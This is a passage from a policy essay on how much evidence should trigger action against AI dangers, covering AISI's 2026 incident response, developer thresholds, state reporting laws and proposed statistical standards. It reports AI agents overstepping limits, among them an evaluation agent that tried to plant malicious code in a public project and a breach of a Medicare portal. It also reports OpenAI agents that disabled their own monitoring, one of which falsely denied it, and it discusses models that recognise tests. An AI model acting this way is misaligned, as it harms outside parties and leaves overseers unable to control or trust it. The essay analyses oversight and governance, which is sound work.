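The incident behind the table began on 25 July 2026. AISI discovered it on the morning of 28 July, when its security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and found that it had tried to get malicious code into a public software project. They declared a security incident, stopped all related evaluations and cut off internal access to the most capable models. Within an hour of the alert, they had ended every run and isolated the machines. The law firm Pinsent Masons says AISI briefed the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's authority on cyberattacks, the same day.

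AISI then reviewed all 122 runs with automated searches and by hand. It notified GitHub, the website where most of the activity took place, and contacted others whom the agents had targeted. In August it published its findings. It had found no resulting harm, partly because a human maintainer had refused the malicious code, but it admitted that several attempts had come close to succeeding.

AISI also paused its riskiest cyber evaluations and named three changes that it would make before resuming them:

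- It would control the agents' internet access tightly, and staff would have to justify any access they granted.
- It would monitor evaluations while they ran, so that staff could block an agent that went beyond its task.
- It would redesign the evaluations on the assumption that a capable model may exceed its instructions, and check that each task could be solved in the intended way.

On 1 October, AISI announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it had made all three changes with help from the National Cyber Security Centre and could resume most of its evaluations. The pause had lasted about nine weeks.

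AISI rightly applied a very low threshold for stopping. It acted after one alarm and a few minutes' reading, before anyone knew how many runs were affected. By stopping, AISI gave up some computing time and some knowledge about new models, and it could restart whenever it chose. If it had continued, an agent might have harmed a stranger. Even a small probability of that justified an hour's halt, and by August AISI had much better evidence for the longer pause.

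The closest precedent is the halt to recombinant DNA experiments that Paul Berg's group called for in 1974, when scientists also stopped their own work. Berg's group acted before anything had gone wrong and set a date for a meeting, whereas AISI acted after a near miss and set conditions. Conditions suit this case better because a date can pass before anyone has fixed the problem. They also protected the institute from the opposite failure, in which nobody dares to lift the suspension.

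AISI took longer to recognise the danger than to respond to it. It had accepted open internet access when models were weaker, and says it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as they improved. It already had fine-grained network controls on all its other evaluations. Nobody had built a monitor for this test, so AISI's general security monitoring caught the activity, three days after it began.

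The institute also judged for itself whether it had met its own conditions. In August it said it intended to have METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, review the incident independently, but the two had not yet agreed on the scope. AISI was also checking past evaluations for similar behaviour it might have missed. Any further cases would affect estimates of how often the behaviour occurs, which the ten runs in one exercise cannot establish alone.

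In August, AISI could not say how far the agent had believed that it was in a fictional scenario, which would have made its conduct less alarming. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (UK AI Security Institute, October 2026) reduced that doubt. It reports that when staff replayed the scenario and told Mythos 5 that its target was a real, unrelated person, the rate of attacks did not fall. A drug regulator would call this a rechallenge, though AISI could repeat it safely in a simulation, which a doctor cannot do with a sick patient.

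In the US, NIST, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA drew similar lessons that month in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). The seventh of its ten practices is to verify and strengthen containment before resuming, as AISI had done, and the ninth is to notify the government. The document defines a "control incident" as significant action that nobody instructed and that breaks the operator's explicit or implicit limits. Including implicit limits matters because AISI had never told its agents what they must not do online. All ten practices are voluntary, although a week earlier President Trump's AI task force had said that developers must report security incidents.

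### Triggers that developers set for themselves

AISI's pause applied only to AISI. Developers make the decisions about the models themselves, and some have written down in advance what evidence will make them act.

Anthropic used such a trigger on 22 May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards than any of its earlier models. Its policy required these safeguards for a model that could substantially help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not found that Opus 4 could do so, but said it could no longer clearly rule this out, as it had for every previous model. In one of its trials, people drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with Opus 4 scored 63% on average, and those with only the internet scored 25%.

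This is a rule-out standard, under which a body acts unless it can show that the danger is absent. It makes sense here because the safeguards imposed a small burden relative to the harm. They were mainly filters on a narrow range of questions about weapons and tighter security against theft of the model. The filters will have blocked a few researchers with legitimate questions. If Anthropic had used the same standard to decide whether to release the model at all, a false alarm would have had far worse consequences.

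In November 2026 Anthropic went further and acted on a forecast. Its policy has a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, which applies whether the speed-up is observed or expected. On 10 November, in an amended filing for its planned share sale, it said it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models.

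There was also some evidence from observation. Five days earlier, in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR had estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot judge whether observation alone would have been enough.

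A trigger based on expectations suits this danger because a self-reinforcing process leaves little time to react once the evidence is clear. Its weakness is that it relies on the company's own expectations. Outsiders cannot tell when Anthropic should have formed them, and a less scrupulous developer could avoid the threshold by lowering its expectations.

The response can also be small. On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (how well a model's aims match its makers' intentions). He said no incident had prompted the delay. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026) that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

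METR has also examined how Anthropic concludes that no action is needed. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. In its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 20 October, METR's best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm. METR gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

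The reason for a low-risk verdict matters more than the verdict itself, because a low risk that depends on models' limited ability will rise as they improve, even if the company's safety work stays as good as it is. METR also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. If reassuring results were 95% likely when the risk is low and 80% likely when it is not, seeing them should raise the odds that the risk is low by less than a fifth.

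Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. The review shows the value of access, but Anthropic granted that access voluntarily, and METR, like AISI, cannot require a company to fix the problems it finds.

### Reporting triggers in state law

American states have begun to require AI developers to report safety incidents. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives large developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency office, and 24 hours to alert an authority if people face an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act will set a normal limit of 72 hours from 1 January 2027. According to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026), the act applies to frontier developers with annual revenue over $500 million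 and carries fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. That is at most 0.2% of such a company's revenue, compared with the 3% that the European Commission can impose.

The deadline matters less than the event that starts the clock. California's definition covers four kinds of event:

- Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, and death or injury results.
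- A catastrophic risk, such as an attack that kills more than 50 people, materialises and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results.
- A model deceives its developer to get round controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

California's first three reporting triggers require harm. AISI's incident would not have met any of the four, even if AISI had been a developer, because nobody was hurt and the agents deceived outsiders rather than AISI. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal, and the government did not learn of it until September, according to *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, November 2026). The first three triggers would not have required a report of that breach either, unless someone was physically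 injured.

The fourth trigger can catch a near miss, but the developer must first judge whether it applies. In October OpenAI described two cases in which its agents had weakened its safety monitoring, and one had then falsely denied doing so. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (October 2026), OpenAI said this might be "benign" over-persistence, though it had no satisfying explanation. A company that sincerely believes the benign account may conclude that the risk of catastrophe has not materially grown and that it need not report.

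Illinois has passed a similar law, SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027. As a check on such judgements, it will require large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028, the first such requirement in any state, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, July 2026).

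## Proposed standards of evidence for AI, tested against the record

Researchers still dispute how much evidence should justify acting on a danger from AI. California's reporting rules and the companies' own triggers are early answers. The experience of drug regulators, FATF and the IAEA suggests three tests for any proposed standard: whether it could have shortened the delays in those fields, whether it limits false alarms or makes them easy to undo, and whether an institute that cannot compel anyone could use it.

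### Waiting for evidence of added risk

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, want governments to restrict AI only when there is strong evidence that it adds to existing dangers, and meanwhile to invest in resilience, society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. They set out the latest version of this argument in May 2026 in the Knight Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*. They think a government needs a stronger justification when it acts on anticipated harm, restricts people who did not cause the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking. In their view, voluntary testing before release needs relatively little justification.

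Narayanan and Kapoor's best argument is that restrictions on AI would be hard to enforce. Nuclear controls were costly but partly workable, because a bomb needs material that is hard to make. AI has no such bottleneck, and they estimate that models anyone can download are only months behind the best ones. If restrictions delay access by only a few months, lasting protection has to come from other measures, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA or paying people to find flaws in hospital software. Those measures also help against attackers who don't use AI, so they are worth having even if the fears about AI are wrong.

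The Knight Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* also rejects the use of probabilities. It argues that a sound estimate needs either similar past cases, as in car insurance, or an exact model, as in poker. AI catastrophe has neither, and forecasters' numbers differ by orders of magnitude. This is a serious objection to a ban but a weaker one to a step with little downside. If estimates of a danger run from 2% to 40%, every forecaster should support an action that is justified at a 1% risk, and none should support one that is justified only at 50%. The disagreement matters only for actions with thresholds between 2% and 40%.

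The position's weak point is that it requires waiting for evidence. For four years Merck could say that no trial had shown rofecoxib to be worse than a placebo, and a standard that demanded proof of added risk would have supported the company. Evidence about AI can also arrive after developers have replaced the models tested, as it did in the laboratory trial of novices. The position does much better on false alarms, since it would have spared smokers the years in which a warning discouraged them from taking varenicline. An institute can carry out part of the position by telling defenders what its tests find. The rest requires governments to fund and coordinate the work, and Narayanan and Kapoor concede that Washington has been bad at both.

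### Rules that produce evidence

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, reply that governments cannot count on evidence of danger emerging while they wait. Companies choose what to disclose. Lawyers advise them not to write down hazards because a court may later see the document, so a developer that looks hard for problems can end up worse off than one that does not. A new kind of harm also leaves no evidence before it first occurs. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine times without disaster, which helped engineers discount warnings before the tenth launch. The tobacco industry spent years calling for more research to delay regulation.

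They therefore distinguish two kinds of rule. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with AI, and limited evidence can be a good reason to postpone them. Process rules govern how developers work, for example by requiring them to register models, commission outside risk assessments or report incidents. Limited evidence is a reason to adopt process rules, because they will produce the missing evidence. The paper lists 15 such measures. By February 2025 the European Union had fully adopted nine of them, and Britain had adopted one by setting up its institute.

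*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) makes similar recommendations to Governor Gavin Newsom, who had vetoed an AI safety bill the year before. It counts simulations, adversarial testing and historical comparison as evidence, alongside harm that people have already suffered. It recommends public disclosure, whistleblower protection, a system for reporting harmful events, and thresholds that officials can revise or replace as the technology changes.

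The two groups differ mainly over strong rules. Casper and colleagues criticise an earlier article, which Bommasani and Narayanan co-wrote, for demanding a high standard of evidence before governments adopt "highly committal policy". They add that five of its 17 writers had industry ties the article did not list. Such ties are a reason to check the article's argument carefully, but they do not refute it.

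Rules that produce evidence would have shortened some delays. If the FDA had been able to order a placebo-controlled trial of rofecoxib in 2001, it might have learned years earlier whether the drug raised the risk of heart attacks. But better evidence does little if a regulator hesitates to act on it. Reports of harm from drugs now come sooner, yet drug regulators have not consistently acted on them faster.

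Process rules are also more burdensome than Casper and colleagues suggest. They call the risk of needless paperwork "practically negligible" when a government asks developers to register large models, which is fair. But FATF's Travel Rule is also a process rule, and companies in the countries that adopted it early got little in return for complying. The EU required drug companies to search its side-effect database, but the searches turned up almost nothing before the EU dropped the requirement. Process rules need review dates as much as bans do. An institute without legal powers cannot impose process rules, but it can ask developers for documents and publish the names of those that refuse.

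### Commitments made in advance

Setting the response before the evidence arrives is meant to stop that hesitation. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea, explained it in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). A developer promises to have certain safeguards in place if a model reaches a named capability, and to delay the model if they are not ready. His main example is the capability to guide a novice through making a chemical or biological weapon.

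The commitment is attractive because people who disagree about the future can sign the same text. Someone who expects the capability next year can expect safeguards then, while someone who thinks it will never arrive agrees to little more than testing. The commitment also defines what testers should look for. Ideally, they would give determined novices the model and see whether they could build the weapon. Nobody can run that experiment, so testers use easier tasks and act when a model comes near the trigger, which leaves a margin for error.

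Measurable triggers have proved hard to write. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (January 2026) finds that current thresholds describe intolerable outcomes but offer no reliable way to measure how close a model is to them. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) would base misuse thresholds on expected harm, estimated by comparing scenarios with and without AI. It found too little evidence to support a numerical threshold for biological weapons.

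A larger difficulty appeared in February 2026, when Anthropic rewrote its policy and dropped several firm commitments. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company's main reason was that slowing down alone would let less careful competitors take the lead. The company also said the old policy had discouraged it from declaring that a model had reached a threshold, because doing so would bring very costly safeguards or even a pause. Karnofsky supported the change. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he recalls that such policies were meant to make companies hurry, which did not require ironclad promises. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a critical commentary by thezvi, reports that Karnofsky now considers the specific commitments a mistake.

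Members of the IAEA's Board had the same incentive when they delayed findings to protect a negotiation. With Libya, the Board avoided the problem by separating the finding from any penalty. The equivalent for AI is that an outside body declares that a model has crossed a threshold, and the response is decided separately. An institute with access to the model can make that declaration without legal powers.

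Advance commitments would have helped most where strong evidence was already available, as it was for 67 months before the Board made its finding on Iran's undeclared sites. They help less with false alarms. The FDA committed in advance to fixed limits on heart risk for diabetes drugs, then took twelve years to propose dropping them, although the trials had found no other drug that raised concerns like those about rosiglitazone.

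Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, borrows a partial answer from banking, where banks must automatically hold more capital against riskier loans. In his scheme, safeguards tighten when AI capabilities advance quickly and relax when progress slows, and a dangerous test result tightens them at once. He proposes a voluntary pilot because no American agency can currently require developers to submit the reports the scheme needs.

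### Asking developers to prove safety

Drug approval puts the burden of proof on the company, which is why Frances Kelsey could hold up thalidomide without showing that it was dangerous. The same rule for AI would require a developer to present a safety case, a structured argument that several kinds of evidence together justify releasing a model. This makes sense because the developer has the best access to the model and the money to test it.

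How much a test can prove depends on how rare the harm is. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) considers a tester who sends a model 520 harmful requests, the size of one well-known test set, and gets no harmful answer. That result is about 14 times as likely from a model that gives a harmful answer once in 200 requests as from one that does so once in 100. If the rates are one in 2,000 and one in 1,000, it is only 1.3 times as likely from the safer model, which is hardly evidence.

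The same formula gives the number of clean answers an approval body would need. Suppose the body thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is the riskier of the two, and will approve the model only if that chance falls below 1%. The test must then reduce the odds by a factor of 11. If the riskier model misbehaves once in 100 requests, this takes about 480 clean answers. At one in 1,000 it takes about 4,800, and at one in 100,000 about 480,000, well beyond the 100,000 that Kaur uses as a feasible limit.

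Skilled attackers can learn more from far fewer attempts. If a team would break an unsafe model 90% of the time and a safe one 10% of the time, one failure to break a model divides the odds that it is unsafe by nine. But a team that breaks nearly everything learns little from success. AISI's testers have beaten every system so far, so the hours they needed are more informative than their success.

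Of the proposed standards, requiring proof of safety is the best at preventing late action, since it can stop a harmful product before anyone uses it. It is also the most prone to false alarms, because it holds back every harmless product until the maker has documented its safety. An institute cannot impose this requirement, but it can examine the safety cases that developers offer and state how much each test could have shown.

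### Two statistical proposals

Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, object that laws such as the EU's AI Act require systems to be safe without specifying how safe. They take aviation as their model, where a safety-critical function may fail no more than once in a billion hours. A public authority would first set the highest acceptable failure rate and the range of conditions it covers, a political choice like setting a speed limit. A statistical tool would then check whether the system stays within the limit.

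A car's emergency braking system, for example, has to recognise pedestrians. To test it, the tool takes a photograph of a pedestrian and makes many slightly altered copies, adding glare or lens scratches. For each copy, it records the system's confidence in the wrong answer it rates most likely. If these scores follow a normal curve, the tool can calculate how often the system would choose a wrong answer. It repeats this for many photographs, averages the results and adds a margin for sampling error. The system passes if the total is below the limit. The test needs no access to the system's inner workings, and the developer can repeat it after every update.

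The method has two serious limits. When testers introduced random typing errors into text, the scores often did not follow a normal curve, so the formal guarantee no longer held. The estimates were still within 0.17 percentage points of the truth, an error that is very small for a failure rate of 5% but more than a million times the aviation limit. The method also needs very large samples. With the inequality Levy and Perl use, a 99% guarantee of no more than one failure in 1,000 takes about 2.3 million sampled inputs, and a guarantee of no more than one in a billion would take about two billion billion.

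Levy and Perl also leave out deliberate attacks, so their certificate suits a braking system better than a chatbot that someone is trying to get weapons advice from. The certificate would make false alarms easier to settle, since anyone could rerun the test against the published limit. An institute could run the test, but only a body with legal authority could make the limit binding.

Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, propose software to monitor systems already in use. It would track what a system receives and does, predict its next response, and keep updating the probability that its data, hardware or model has become a source of risk. The response to that risk would get stronger as the probability rises.

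In Banerjee and Raju's example, an assistant that gives clinicians information about medicines usually cites a source or suggests a review. One day it states confidently, with no source, that a combination of drugs needs no monitoring. The monitor had given replies of that kind a 4% chance, and it now puts the probability of a problem with the data at 97.7%. Up to 30%, the monitor would change nothing. Between 30% and 90%, it would cut off a doubtful source of information, and above 90% it would also require two approved sources to agree before the assistant could give a confident answer.

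Under the threshold rule, the 30% line implies that a miss is a little more than twice as bad as a false alarm. The 90% line implies that the extra restriction does nine times as much harm when it is needless as it does good when it is needed. Grading the steps this way is sensible, and each step is reversible.

The probabilities are the weak part of the proposal, because Banerjee and Raju chose the 97.7% for illustration and nobody has tried the system on a real product. A reply with a 4% chance of occurring would appear about 40 times in every 1,000 questions even if nothing were wrong. Distinguishing those replies from a real fault requires records of past failures with known causes, and few exist. The restriction also stays in place after the probability falls back to 2%, because the system leaves its current settings unchanged when readings are low. A mistaken restriction could therefore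 last for years, as some drug warnings have. A hospital or developer could run such a monitor, but an institute could not, because the monitor has to be able to change the system it watches.

### A graded scheme for an institute without powers

An institute that cannot give orders can still inform people, run tests, recommend safeguards and advise a delay. The threshold rule can put these steps in order. Suppose a new model might let unskilled people break into computer networks, which would do 1,000 units of harm if nobody responded.

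- Telling the developer and the likely targets in confidence costs 2 units and prevents 200.
- Safeguards, such as filters on certain requests, cost 50 more and prevent another 500.
- Delaying the release costs 150 more and prevents another 200.
- A further test costs 10. It flags 90% of dangerous models and 5% of harmless ones.

All these numbers are invented, as is the starting probability of 1% that the model is dangerous.

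| Step | Probability needed | Evidence that reaches it | Expiry date | What reverses it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inform | Above 1% | One credible report | 90 days | The institute traces the report to an error |
| Test further | Above 3% | A report more than three times as likely if the danger is real | 30 days, by which time the institute must give a result | A clean test, which cuts the probability to about 0.3% |
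| Recommend safeguards | Above 10% | One test that flags the model, which raises the probability to 15% | Six months, or the release of a successor if sooner | A clean result from a second, independent test, which cuts it to about 2% |
| Advise delay | Above 75% | Two independent tests that flag the model, which raise it to 77% | 30 days, renewable only after a new test | A clean third test, which cuts it to about 26% |

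The threshold for delay is high because the safeguards already prevent most of the harm. A delay also expires sooner than the other measures that burden the developer, because its burden grows every week.

Under the scheme, VIGOR's likelihood ratio of about 13 would have raised a 1% suspicion that rofecoxib was harmful to about 12%. That would have been enough for a strong warning in 2000 instead of 2002, but far too little for withdrawal. Expiry dates would have made the FDA justify varenicline's boxed warning again after the reassuring studies of 2011, though the agency might well have renewed it.

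An expiry date also gives a developer a reason to stall. The countdown to expiry should therefore stop if the developer refuses a new test, and the institute should publish the refusal. A refusal should not move the institute up a step, since innocent parties also refuse. The institute should discount its own clean results when it had poor access to the model. In Mehta's provisional weights, an hour of testing through an ordinary user account counts for a fifth of an hour with full access.

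The scheme relies entirely on publicity, and a government can stop its own institute from publishing. If the institute published the table before testing began, outsiders could at least notice when it departed from it. Publicity can also provoke a stronger reaction than intended, as it can with FATF's grey list. A notice that recommends filters should therefore state plainly that it does not advise customers to stop using the model.

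### Where the comparison breaks

The older bodies have had many more cases to learn from. Nobody knows what share of AI warnings prove real, and the scheme is sensitive to that share. If the starting probability were 0.1% instead of 1%, two tests that flagged the model would raise it only to about 24%, enough for safeguards but not for delay. The tests' error rates are also uncertain because there have been so few cases. To learn that a test catches 90% of dangerous models, testers need a supply of models they already know to be dangerous.

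AI institutes also lack usage counts comparable to the dose counts used to calculate the clotting rate for the Johnson & Johnson vaccine. Twenty reports of an AI agent deleting files could mean twenty failures in a million tasks or in a billion. The public AI Incident Database does not help much because, as Narayanan and Kapoor point out, it draws on news reports and so reflects what journalists choose to cover. The lack of usage counts is the easiest gap to close, since developers have the figures and could be required by law to report them.

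People who misuse AI look for the rare request that works and then share it, so an average failure rate understates the danger. Kaur adds that if a model recognises a test and settles on a single strategy for all of it, further requests provide little new evidence, because they all reflect the same decision. The IAEA is a better guide here than the FDA, because its methods assume an opponent who hides things, whereas a medicine does not try to pass its trials. The closest equivalent of the IAEA's short-notice inspections would be tests that a model cannot tell apart from ordinary use.

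Regulators can withdraw a drug, but nobody can recall a model's weights once a developer has published them. Karnofsky stressed that anyone with the weights can also remove the safeguards. In the invented example, safeguards would then prevent no harm, and delay would be the only strong step left. If delay gave defenders time to prevent 700 units of harm at a cost of 150, its threshold would fall from 75% to about 21%. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that a rival may publish an equally capable model within months. If delay therefore prevented only 200 units, the threshold would return to 75%. Advice on open release thus depends as much on what other developers are about to do as on the model itself.

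Models also change faster than regulators work, and a developer may replace one within the five months that the EMA needs to assess a simple signal. Findings stay relevant longer if they concern something that persists from one model to the next, such as a jailbreak that works on several models or a laboratory's weak containment. Testing can also be faster for AI than for drugs. European regulators waited nine years for the RECORD trial, whereas AISI needed less than three months to replay its July incident and publish the results.
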